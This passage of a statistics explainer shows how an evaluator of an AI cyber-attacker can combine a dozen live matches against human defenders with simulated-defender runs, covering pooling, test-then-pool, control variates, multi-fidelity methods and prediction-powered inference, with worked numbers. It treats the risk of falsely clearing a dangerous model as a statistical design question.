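As m grows, 2/m disappears and the limit falls to σ/√n, which is one live standard error. Relying entirely on the simulated runs is therefore better than relying on the live matches only if the gap is smaller than that.

For the invented study, the rule gives these limits and typical errors:

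| Weight given to simulated results | Gap must be below | Typical error if b = 0 | If b = 0.10 | If b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 4 matches | 0.36 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| 12 matches | 0.24 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| 60 matches | 0.16 | 0.023 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Full reliance | 0.136 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

The estimated gap of 0.25 is just above the limit for 12 borrowed matches and nearly twice the limit for full reliance. If it were exactly right, the simulated results would help only if she counted them as ten matches or fewer. The best weight is σ²/b², which comes to 3.6 matches, and it cuts the typical error from 0.136 to 0.120. Three hundred simulated runs would then be worth about as much as four more live matches. (If she knew both the size and the sign of the gap, she could simply subtract it. Methods built on paired matches do this with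 an estimate of the gap.)

Allowing for the noise in 300 runs barely changes the limits, lowering the one for 12 borrowed matches from 0.236 to 0.234. The number of live matches matters far more. With 50 live matches, the live standard error would be 0.067, so a simulated defender with a gap of 0.10 would be a good substitute for 12 live matches but a poor one for 50.

### Why harmful gaps are hard to see

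The rule requires a value for b, but the evaluator has only an estimate. Comparing the 300 further runs with the live matches gives 0.27, with a standard error of 0.139, slightly larger than the 0.136 for θ itself. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. When the sources are independent, the estimated gap is the difference between two averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs. Estimating the gap is therefore at least as hard as estimating θ.

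A two-sided 5% significance test detects a gap when the live rate differs from the simulated rate by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is one live standard error (0.136), the test detects it only about 17% of the time. That rises to about 41% at a gap of 0.24, the limit for 12 borrowed matches, and to 80% at a gap of about 0.38. Under full reliance, gaps between 0.136 and 0.38 do harm, and the test will often fail to detect them.

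Playing more live matches reduces the damage from borrowing, because the live standard error shrinks, but it doesn't make the break-even gap easier to detect. Under full reliance, that gap is always one live standard error, so the test always has a 17% chance of detecting it.

The weight can also be set from the data. Oberst and colleagues propose a formula that gives the biased source less weight as the observed difference grows. On the invented data, it gives the simulated rate a weight of 0.20, equivalent to about three borrowed matches, and an estimate of 0.39. They plotted the mean squared error of this method and several others, relative to that of the unbiased source alone, against the size of the bias. No method can have a lower error than the unbiased source alone at every bias, because a classical result by Charles Stein rules that out for a single quantity.

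In Oberst and colleagues' main example, with two independent sources of equal size, the formula beat the unbiased source as long as the bias was below about two standard errors. Most of the methods did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to hurt but still hard to detect. Each source in these simulations had at least 500 observations, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for a dozen wins and losses. They also describe a result by Chen and colleagues that, constant factors aside, pooling gives the best worst-case performance when the bias is below about one standard error of the unbiased trial, and using the trial alone does when the bias is larger.

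### Testing first and pooling afterwards

Many researchers use the significance test to decide whether to borrow outside data, in a procedure called test-then-pool. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) defines this as comparing the current and outside data, then using all the outside data if the difference is not significant and discarding it otherwise.

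The evaluator's data pass the test, because the difference between the live rate of 0.33 and the simulated rate of 0.60 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 cutoff. An exact calculation gives a similar result. If the live success rate were 0.60, the attacker would win four or fewer of 12 matches with probability 0.057. So she pools the live and simulated results and gets 184 wins in 312 trials, or 0.59, with a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.64. If the attacker had won three live matches instead of four, the test would have rejected pooling and her estimate would have been 0.25 rather than 0.59.

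Suppose the true live success rate is one in three and the study is repeated many times. The exact test detects the gap between the simulated and live rates in 39% of the repeats. In the other 61%, the pooled interval is close to 0.60 and excludes the true rate. The evaluator's "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate at most 39% of the time.

Published simulations have found milder versions of this failure. In *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022), coverage under two versions of test-then-pool fell to 0.79 and 0.76 as the outside data became more biased. *Considerations for pooling real-world data as a comparator cohort* simulated a trial with two outside comparison groups, one of them biased, and tested for disagreement at a lenient 10% level. The test detected a gap of 30 percentage points in only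 64% of trials. In the rest, the pooled analysis falsely found a benefit 30% of the time, which made the overall false-positive rate about 11%, though always pooling would have been worse.

The review *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) gives two reasons why testing for bias before pooling data can fail. Small trials lack the power to detect bias, and the all-or-nothing decision to pool ignores how much the sources disagree. Even when the two sources agree perfectly, the final test can produce too many false positives unless researchers adjust it for the earlier decision to pool, according to *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

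A stricter test for pooling helps somewhat. At the 20% level, the evaluator would have rejected pooling with four wins. But if the live rate were one in three, she would still pool in 37% of studies. She would also sometimes discard good simulated results.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so researchers may pool borrowed and new results only after showing that the gap between them is smaller than a stated margin. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* examines such a design for trials in rare diseases. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026) compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of only averages, and reports more power than standard test-then-pool without extra false positives. If matches are recorded only as wins or losses, though, the average already describes the whole distribution.

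With 12 live matches, equivalence testing cannot show that the gap between the simulated and live rates is small enough to justify relying fully on the simulated runs. To show at the usual 5% level that the gap is within a margin, the evaluator needs that margin to exceed 1.645 standard errors, even if the two rates come out identical. She would need about 40 live matches to show that the gap is below 0.136. But with that many matches, the live standard error would be about 0.08, and a gap of 0.136 would be too large for full reliance.

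### What strict error control costs

So far the aim has been an accurate estimate, but evaluators often need a yes-or-no answer instead, such as whether a success rate exceeds some threshold. A test for such a question has a false-positive rate, the chance of a yes when the true answer is no, and a power, the chance of a yes when the true answer is yes. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that, in the usual situations, borrowing cannot increase power while keeping the false-positive rate the same.

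The proof starts from the fact that the outside results are already fixed when the new trial begins. Any borrowing rule, even an adaptive one, therefore amounts to a list of new results that lead to a yes. For one-sided questions about a success rate, the most powerful list at a given false-positive rate is known to contain every result where the number of successes passes a cutoff. A borrowing rule that respects that rate can at most match the power of the test that ignores the outside data.

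One example is a trial in 40 children that tests whether more than 20% respond to a drug. Without borrowing, the trial needs 13 responders to conclude yes, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. Test-then-pool first tests whether the two groups differ and, if it finds no significant difference, tests the pooled data. With a 20% level for the first test and 5% for the second, it lowers the cutoff to 11 children but raises the false-positive rate to about 16%. Tightening the second test to 2% brings the false-positive rate back under control but returns the cutoff to 13. Three kinds of Bayesian borrowing (power priors, mixture priors and hierarchical models) gave the same result once their thresholds were adjusted.

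Pooling outside results with new ones could add statistical power if the outside results varied from study to study and both came from the same process. Simulated-defender runs do not come from the same process as matches against human defenders.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argued against requiring strict control of the false-positive rate when the outside information is trustworthy, not against borrowing itself. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, openly accepts this trade-off in the Tigris trial, whose planned analysis uses earlier data to gain power but has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit that doesn't exist.

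If a higher false-positive rate is acceptable, it makes sense to decide in advance how much higher. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) describes a method that uses a weight to set the test's false-positive rate between the standard rate and the rate that full borrowing would imply. A weight of one half puts it midway. In the adaptive version, the weight depends on how well the two sources agree, and researchers can still cap the false-positive rate.

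*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to trials that borrow data for the comparison group. Unrestricted borrowing in these trials can push the false-positive rate towards 100% as the outside data diverge from the truth, so the paper's method caps the rate and can phase out borrowing as the observed conflict grows. When the conflict is small, borrowing can still improve decisions. *Error-Controlled Borrowing* instead limits false positives as long as the real gap is no larger than a size chosen beforehand.

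Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to judging borrowing by its type I error rate. Calculations of that rate fix the true value and the outside result separately, then work out how new data would behave. If the borrowing model is right, the true value and the outside result are closely related, and the combinations that produce alarming error rates would hardly ever occur. Friede and Röver would rather build possible disagreement into the model, for instance by giving the outside data their own parameter.

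Their point about rare combinations carries little weight for a simulated defender, because its success rate isn't closely tied to the human one and the two could easily differ a lot. Their advice to model the disagreement suits the evaluator better, since the parameter b does this and priors that adapt to disagreement make use of it.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

For a safety evaluation, the costly mistake is often to clear a dangerous model. Suppose a policy counts a live success rate of 0.50 or more as dangerous, and the evaluator may clear the model only if she would wrongly do so at most 5% of the time. A false positive here is a false reassurance. With 12 live matches, the choices are:

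| Most live wins at which she clears the model | Chance of clearing it if θ = 0.50 | Chance of clearing it if θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 39% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 84% |

Only the first row meets the 5% requirement, so her actual result of four wins does not clear the model.

Now suppose she switches to a tougher simulated defender, which the attacker beats in only a quarter of runs, and counts those runs as 12 matches with three wins. She pools them with her 12 live matches and can clear the model if the attacker wins seven or fewer of the 24, which would happen only 3.2% of the time at a true rate of 0.50. Since three of those wins come from the simulated runs, she can clear it with up to four live wins. She calculates a 3.2% risk of false reassurance, but if human teams really lose half their matches, the risk is 19%. She could have had the same risk and the same power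 without any simulated runs by setting the cutoff at four live wins.

A 10% ceiling on false reassurance would allow three wins, which would raise her chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.25 from 39% to 65%. That may be a reasonable trade if she has good reason to think the gap is small, and it makes the risk explicit.

The original simulated defender, which loses 60% of its runs, causes the opposite problem. Counted as 12 matches, its results add seven wins, so she could clear the model only if it won no live matches. She would almost never clear a dangerous model, but she would clear a model with a true win rate of 0.25 only 3% of the time. A simulated defender that is too easy to beat makes a harmless model hard to clear and could lead her to conclude wrongly that it is dangerous, whereas one that is too hard to beat makes a dangerous model look safe.

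The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says that the usual 2.5% false-positive criterion may not be appropriate when a trial borrows data. It describes choosing a threshold by weighing the loss from approving an ineffective drug against the loss from rejecting an effective one. If wrongly clearing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, for example, the evaluator should clear it only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 20. But that probability depends on the prior, so an overly strong simulated defender would make the estimate too low.

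The guidance also warns that undiscounted data from adults can overwhelm a trial in children whatever the children's results are, and recommends simulating a wide range of conflicts between the two datasets beforehand. An evaluator's simulations should include cases where the success rate in live matches is well above the rate in simulated-defender runs.

She also cannot assume she knows the direction of the gap. On the Swedish range, the script was worse than people at limiting damage from one attacker and better with the other. A program that shuts down harmless machines as readily as that script did could make an AI attacker look much less capable than it would be against a human team.

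## Paired runs, control variates and several levels of fidelity

Pooling lets the simulation gap bias the estimate, but with the 12 paired matches the evaluator can use simulated runs in a way that does not depend on the size of the gap. A run against the simulated defender gives some information about how easy the scenario is, even if that defender is much weaker or stronger than a human team.

Her 12 live scenarios are a small random draw from a large pool, so they may by chance be easier or harder than the pool average. Suppose the attacker beat the simulated defender in 58% of those 12 scenarios but in only 45% of the 300 additional ones. The 12 were probably easier than usual, and the live win rate of 0.33 is probably too high. A control variate is a quantity that is easy to measure and correlated with one that is harder to measure, so it can be used to cancel part of the noise in this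 way.

### The estimator and its best weight

Let Ȳ be the average live result over the n paired matches, X̄paired the average simulated result over the same scenarios, and X̄further the average over the N further simulated runs. The control variate estimate is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(X̄further − X̄paired)

The weight λ sets how far the live average moves for a given difference between the two simulated averages. At λ = 0, the simulated runs have no influence. At λ = 0.55, the estimate in the example above would fall from 0.33 to 0.26.

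If the evaluator fixes λ beforehand, the estimate is unbiased for any value she picks. Both simulated averages come from random draws from the same pool, so they have the same long-run value and the difference between them averages zero. The choice of λ affects only the variance. Since Ȳ − λX̄paired is an average of n independent values of Y − λX, and the further runs use separate scenarios,

variance = Var(Y − λX)/n + λ²Var(X)/N

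Write σY and σX for the standard deviations of the live and simulated results. Expanding the first term gives

variance = (σY² − 2λρσYσX + λ²σX²)/n + λ²σX²/N

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back into the formula gives the smallest variance:

best λ = N/(N + n) × ρσY/σX

smallest variance = (σY²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

The factor σY²/n is the variance of the estimate from live matches alone. With unlimited simulated runs, N/(N + n) approaches 1, so the variance falls to (1 − ρ²)σY²/n. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for several simulated measurements at once and apply it to self-driving cars and robots.

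For wins and losses, ρσY/σX is the live win rate in scenarios where the attacker won the simulated run, minus the live win rate in scenarios where it lost. In the invented data that is 4/7 − 0/5, or 0.57, and multiplying by 300/312 gives λ = 0.55. The estimate is 0.333 + 0.55 × (0.600 − 0.583), or 0.34. Its standard error is 0.136 × √(1 − 0.36 × 0.96), or about 0.110, compared with 0.136 for the live matches alone. She would need about 18 live matches to get the same standard error without simulation.

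The estimate barely moved because the 12 scenarios were typical of the pool. The standard error fell because the simulated runs gave the evaluator evidence of this, which removed part of the uncertainty that came from drawing the scenarios at random.

More simulated runs would barely reduce the standard error. It would have been 0.112 with 100 more runs and 0.109 with an unlimited number. The remaining error comes from differences between live and simulated results that only live matches can average out.

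### Bias without harm, and accuracy without use

If every simulated score were 0.25 too high, both simulated averages would rise by 0.25, so their difference and the estimate would stay the same. A program can be informative even when its results are very wrong. Suppose the attacker beat the program in exactly those scenarios where it lost to people. At a live success rate of one in three, the simulated rate would be off by 0.33. But the correlation would be −1, the best λ would be negative, and we could estimate the live success rate almost perfectly from the simulated runs.

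A program that ignores the scenario and lets the attacker win at random one time in three has a gap of zero, so it would be ideal for pooling if the evaluator knew that. It is useless as a control variate because its results carry no information about which scenarios are easy, so the correlation and the best λ are both zero. For a control variate, a gap matters only when it limits how high the correlation can be.

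Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, use a neural network that predicts test results as their control variate. Any systematic error in its predictions cancels in the estimate, so they train the network to minimize the variance of its errors rather than their size.

### Correlations in robots and cars

The driving tests in *Sim2Val* show how well control variates can work. A simulator rebuilt recorded road scenes, so each real drive had a close simulated counterpart, and the correlations between real and simulated results exceeded 0.9. To estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, *Sim2Val* combined 138 real events with 781 additional simulated ones. It calculates that real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision.

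The same team tested how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed, using 200 paired trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 400 further simulated trials cut the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only 6%. The team equates this with running 38% more real tests, but a 6% lower variance is worth only about 6% more tests. An evaluator with 12 pairs has too few to set any aside for training such a model.

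Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up and place objects. With 60 paired trials, they saved over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72 and over 20% at 0.59. The formula above predicts a saving of nearly half at 0.72. Their saving was smaller partly because they fixed λ at 1 and used more cautious intervals with guaranteed coverage.

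Their most useful result for the evaluator came from changing the scenarios. The correlation of 0.59 was for trials with four starting positions, one much harder than the others. When they dropped the hard position and kept the same robot and simulator, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The original correlation had come mostly from that one position being hard in both the simulator and the real trials. Correlation therefore depends on the range of scenarios as well as on the defender. A program might correlate well with human teams over a pool that mixes very easy and very hard networks, but be no help with a set of similar networks.

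Luck in the simulated runs also lowers the correlation, because a single run may differ from the usual result for its scenario. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 20 simulated trials for each real starting position. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the evaluator's simulated results comes from the attacker's luck, and she plays each of the 12 paired scenarios ten times against the program. The correlation would rise from 0.60 to about 0.68, and her 12 live matches would give about the same precision as 22 live matches alone. This takes 108 extra runs, since the average over the 300 other scenarios is already precise without repeats.

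Results from earlier versions of a system can help too. In one of the driving experiments in *X4Val*, the network learned from 1,000 tests of each of five earlier driving systems and then predicted results for a sixth, which had only 200 tests of its own. The variance fell by 38.4%. A perfect predictor could have removed only about 56%, because there were only 257 further scenarios to apply it to. An evaluator who already has live matches against an older AI attacker could use them in the same way. The estimate for the new attacker stays unbiased if the new matches and the further scenarios come from the pool of interest.

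### How little 12 pairs reveal about the correlation

The correlation of 0.60 is estimated from 12 pairs, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. Across that range, the 12 live matches are worth between 12 and about 44 matches. The interval assumes bell-shaped scores, so it is only a rough guide for wins and losses. A correlation of 0.87 with a program that loses 60% of its runs would require a live success rate of at least 0.53.

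If just one of the attacker's four live wins had come in a scenario that it lost in simulation, and the totals had stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.24 instead of 0.60. The 12 matches would then be worth fewer than 13 live matches without simulation.

Estimating λ from the same pairs also adds noise. For normally distributed scores, it multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3), which is 10/9 for 12 pairs. The evaluator's 12 matches are then equivalent to between 16 and 17 matches instead of about 18. With 12 pairs, the simulated runs remove more variance on average than the noise in λ adds only if the true correlation is above about 0.32.

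She could also fix λ beforehand. Because the variance is a parabola in λ, any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower variance than the live matches alone, and half the best weight keeps three-quarters of the reduction. If she fixes λ at 0.55 and the true correlation is 0.2, her standard error is 0.143, compared with 0.136 from the live matches alone. If she fixes it at 0.275, her standard error exceeds 0.136 only when the true correlation is below about 0.15. A cautious weight gives up little precision, so it is the better choice when she will get only a dozen matches.

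Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, study the same problem in engineering, where simulations often take so much computing that only 5 to 20 pairs are possible. They found that errors in the correlation matter far more than errors in the standard deviations. Their method takes a range of plausible correlations and picks the value that limits the worst expected loss across it. On a NASA problem about landing spacecraft, this gave more precise estimates than the raw correlation when pairs and budgets were small. Their outputs were continuous, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to wins and losses.

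### Adding more levels

The evaluator could also run the attacker against a scripted defender, or on the same range with no defender at all. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, extend control variates to any number of levels. Their method, multi-fidelity Monte Carlo, ranks the levels by their correlation with the most realistic one and uses nested sets of scenarios. For example, the attacker might play 12 scenarios against human teams, 30 against an AI defender (including those 12) and 600 against a script (including those 30). The estimate then has three parts:

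estimate = live average over 12
+ λ₁(AI-defender average over 30 − AI-defender average over 12)
+ λ₂(scripted average over 600 − scripted average over 30)

Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations of the AI-defender and scripted results with the live ones. With the best weights,

variance = σY² × [(1 − ρ₁²)/12 + (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/30 + ρ₂²/600]

Only live matches can average out the first term, because no program tracks that part of the live results. The AI defender tracks the second part but the script does not, so that part is averaged over 30 scenarios. The script tracks the third part, so that part is averaged over all 600.

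If ρ₁ is 0.60 and ρ₂ is 0.40, this design is equivalent to 16.6 live matches, compared with 15.3 if she leaves out the script. With 312 AI-defender scenarios instead of 30, she would already have about 18 without the script. Even unlimited runs at both levels would give her only 18.75. An extra lower-fidelity level therefore helps mainly when runs at the level above it are scarce.

The script also has to be much cheaper to run. With these correlations and the best split of a fixed simulation budget between the two levels, adding the script lowers the variance only if a scripted run costs less than about a seventh of an AI-defender run. Computer models of physical systems often meet this condition easily. In one of Peherstorfer and colleagues' examples, a bending plate, the fastest model was about 270,000 times faster than the most detailed one and still correlated with it at 0.998. In a cyber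 evaluation, the attacker is an expensive language model at every level, so even if an AI defender doubled the cost of a run, replacing it with a script would save only half.

Wins on the undefended range are also useless as a control variate if the attacker wins every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, because a constant cannot correlate with anything. A control variate need not be on the same scale as the live result, so the time the attacker takes to reach its goal there could serve instead. Those times may vary a lot between scenarios, and they would be useful if slower scenarios are also harder to win against people. Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that their method also accepts expert opinions, provided that the expert can judge any scenario. A security specialist's rating of each scenario's difficulty might be the cheapest level.

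### Programs that track different things

Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* that multi-fidelity Monte Carlo can never reduce the variance by more than a single control variate with a known average would. However many levels the evaluator adds, the variance stays at or above (1 − ρ₁²) times that of the live matches. In the design above, the script only helps to estimate the AI defender's average, and the script's results on the 12 live scenarios are not used directly.

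Their alternative, approximate control variates, compares each program directly with the live results. The limit becomes 1 − R², where R² is the share of the live variance that all the programs predict together. The gain depends on how much the programs overlap. Suppose again that the AI defender correlates with the live results at 0.60 and the script at 0.40:

| Correlation between the two programs | R² | Live matches that 12 are worth | After estimating the weights from 12 pairs |
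|---|---|---|---|
| AI defender alone | 0.36 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 19.1 | 15.3 |

The last column again uses the bell-shaped formula, which multiplies the variance by 10/8 for two weights and 12 pairs. Adding the script helps if it captures something that the AI defender misses, such as sensitivity to noisy attacks. If the two programs correlate at 0.5, the script provides almost no new information, and estimating a second weight adds more variance than the script removes. Peherstorfer and colleagues similarly prefer a varied set of models to one made up only of accurate models.

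They also say that a small number of pairs is usually enough to estimate the correlations. That is reasonable for their examples, where the correlations were above 0.99 and the plate example used 100 pairs. It does not hold for a correlation of 0.6 and a dozen pairs, the situation that concerned Stanley and colleagues.

Researchers now use the same ideas to evaluate AI models, where human ratings are expensive and automatic raters vary in price. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which raters should score the same answers, how many answers each combination should score and how to weight the results. The method relies mostly on cheap raters when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows. In three tests with language models, it had lower error than existing methods for the same spending. It needs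 the correlations between all the raters, which it can estimate from a small initial sample or from existing labelled data. An evaluator with several simulated defenders would need the correlations between all the defenders, human and simulated, and could measure those between the simulated ones precisely without any live matches.

### Modelling the difference between live and simulated results

Control variates estimate one average. A different approach models the live result in every scenario, which would also let the evaluator predict scenarios that nobody has played live. It comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, who combined a few runs of a slow, detailed simulator with many runs of a fast, simpler one. Their example was an oil reservoir. Applied here, the model is

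live(s) = β × simulated(s) + δ(s)

The scale factor β measures how strongly live results follow simulated ones, and the discrepancy δ(s) is the part of the live result in scenario s that the scaled simulated result doesn't explain. (Papers on this model usually write the scale factor as ρ, but it is not a correlation.) Both the simulated results and the discrepancy have Gaussian process priors. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. If the simulated defender was too easy to beat on one network, the model predicts that it will also be too easy to beat on similar networks.

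The model extends to several levels of defender, each a scaled version of the one below plus its own discrepancy. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this form for climate simulations. The levels need an agreed ranking, as *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling, with Application to Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2022) notes, and defenders may not have one. On the Swedish range, whether the script or the people ranked higher depended on the attacker.

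If δ is the same in every scenario, the model reduces to a straight line and gives nearly the same answer as the control variate. In the invented data, the fitted line has β = 0.57 and δ = 0, but the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.03 to 0.84. The paired results don't contain enough information to fit more than these two parameters.

The 12 live matches are too few to estimate how the discrepancy varies between scenarios. Suppose six took place on large networks and six on small ones. The evaluator could reliably detect a difference in the program's average error between the two kinds only if it exceeded 0.4.

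Playing more scenarios live, once each, would not show whether the discrepancy between simulated and live results varies by scenario. In the 7 scenarios that the attacker won in simulation, it may have a 57% chance of winning each one live, so the discrepancy is constant and the rest is luck. Or it may always win some of them live and always lose the others, so the discrepancy varies widely and luck plays no part. With one live match per scenario and nothing else known about the scenarios, both explanations predict exactly the same data, even after a thousand matches. Playing some scenarios live more than once would distinguish them.

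When the data cannot determine the discrepancy, the prior does. Suppose the evaluator fixes β at 1 and treats the average discrepancy as a single unknown number, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The 12 pairs suggest a value of −0.25, with a standard error of 0.125. Her estimate of the live success rate then depends on how large a discrepancy she expected:

| Prior standard deviation of the average discrepancy | Estimated live success rate |
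|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 |

With the same 12 matches, an evaluator who trusts the simulated defender gets an estimate close to the simulated rate of 0.60, while one who doesn't trust it gets an estimate close to the live rate.

The model can work with very few high-fidelity runs when each one is rich in information. *MF-Box* (2023), from cosmology, fits a version of it with only three detailed simulations. Each simulation produces a whole curve of how matter clusters at many scales, whereas a live match scored as a win or a loss produces one binary result. Even so, the average of the three curves is often far from the true average, and the scale factor has to change along the curve. Scoring live matches more finely, by the number of machines lost or the time to each stage of the attack, would give the evaluator's model more information.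 It would also avoid a technical difficulty, since the model's predictions have exact formulas when the noise is Gaussian (*Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources*, 2026), and wins and losses do not meet that condition.

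## Prediction-powered inference

Twelve live matches give a rough idea of the simulated defender's average error, but they cannot show how its errors vary between scenarios. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method based on correcting for that average. The method was meant for scientists. For example, a laboratory might have a machine-learning system that predicts the structure of any protein, but only enough time to measure a few. In the evaluator's study, the simulated runs are the predictions and the live matches are the measurements.

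### The simulated average plus the rectifier

The method takes the average simulated result over the further scenarios and adds the average live-minus-simulated difference in the paired matches. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier. In the notation used for control variates,

estimate = X̄further + (Ȳ − X̄paired)

For the invented data, the rectifier is 4/12 − 7/12 = −0.25, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

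The rectifier averages one number from each of the twelve paired matches. The number is −1 if the attacker beat the program but lost to the people (three matches), 0 if both results were the same (nine matches) and 1 if the attacker beat only the people (no matches). These numbers have a variance of 0.1875, and the 300 further simulated results have a variance of 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.1875/12 + 0.24/300) = 0.128, only slightly below the 0.136 from the live matches alone.

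*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), which applies the method to opinion polling, gives a one-line argument that the estimate is unbiased. The simulated average has a long-run value of E[X], and the rectifier has a long-run value of E[Y] − E[X]. Their sum is E[Y], which is θ, whatever the value of E[X]. A terrible simulated defender therefore does not bias the estimate, though it can make it much noisier. With a true live success rate of one in three, 12 paired matches and 300 further runs, five very different programs would all give unbiased estimates:

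| Simulated defender | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Always gets the same result as the human team | 0.027 |
| The program in the invented study | 0.128 |
| Loses every run | 0.136 |
| Wins or loses on a coin flip | 0.200 |
| Always gets the opposite result to the human team | 0.274 |

A program that loses every run has a simulated average of 1 and a rectifier of 4/12 − 1, so the estimate equals the live average, 0.33. The coin-flip program is worse than using no program, and about one in twenty studies that used it would estimate a negative success rate.

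### What the guarantee rests on

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for the method. One is that the measured cases must be chosen at random from the same population as the rest. The evaluator meets this condition by drawing all her scenarios from one pool, but would break it if she ran live matches only on scenarios that suited the human teams.

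The prediction model must also be independent of the measurements used to correct it. Suppose the evaluator edits the simulated defender's instructions after each live match until it gets the same result as the human team in all 12 scenarios. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero. If the attacker wins 45% of the 300 further runs, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.51, about as narrow as 300 live matches would give. But the evaluator fitted the simulated defender to those 12 scenarios, and it may be no more accurate on others than it was before. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their tests on housing prices, using the same data to train and correct the model gave intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

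She could instead adjust the program using live matches from an earlier study. Another option is cross-fitting: adjusting the program on some of the matches, computing the rectifier on the rest, then swapping the groups and averaging. In the simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), cross-fitted intervals had coverage between 94.0% and 95.4%, close to the intended 95%. Each group would produce its own version of the program, and the evaluator would have to run every version on the 300 further scenarios.

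The remaining condition is that the model can make a prediction for every case. If simulated runs crash on the largest networks and the evaluator drops those runs, the further runs cover a different pool from the live matches. Song and colleagues point out that researchers can hardly test the first two conditions with the data, so they have to justify them by the study's design. The evaluator should therefore fix the program version and make the random draw before the first live match.

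### Full weight and tuned weight

The untuned estimate is the control variate estimate with λ = 1. In the usual tuned version, researchers estimate λ from the paired data, so for an average it is a control variate estimate with an estimated weight. On the invented data, the tuned version gives the same 0.34 as before. Survey statisticians have long known the untuned version as the difference estimator, which gives *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) its title, and the tuned version as the generalized regression estimator.

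Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this history and extend the correction to quantities other than averages, without making assumptions about how the model produces its predictions. The evaluator could use this to estimate the median time an attacker needs to reach its goal against human defenders, counting matches it never wins as infinitely long. For each possible time, she would take the share of further simulated runs in which the attacker had succeeded by then and correct it with the paired matches. The estimated median is the time at which the corrected share reaches one half.

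Giving the simulated results full weight gains little in the invented study because subtracting them adds noise as well as removing it. The variance of the live-minus-simulated difference is

Var(Y − X) = Var(Y) + Var(X) − 2Cov(Y, X) = 0.222 + 0.243 − 0.278 = 0.188

The covariance, Cov(Y, X), measures how much the two results vary together. Song and colleagues note that with many further cases, full weight helps only if Var(X) is less than twice the covariance. For wins and losses, the attacker's live success rate must be more than 0.5 higher in scenarios it won in simulation than in those it lost. In the invented data the difference is 0.57, so the condition barely holds. At full weight, the 12 live matches give the same precision as 13.5 live matches without simulation, compared with about 18 at the best weight.

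The margin is also fragile. If one of the four live wins had come in a scenario that the attacker lost in simulation, with the same totals, the estimate would still be 0.35, but its standard error would be 0.174, which is larger than it would be without the simulated runs.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed choosing λ from the data to avoid this problem. They describe tuning as "essentially never worse" than either the untuned method or using the measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, reply that this guarantee holds only for large samples, while the method is most valuable when measurements are scarce. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, they show that tuning beats using the measurements alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 12 matches, the threshold is 0.32, the same as the one found earlier for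 an estimated control variate weight.

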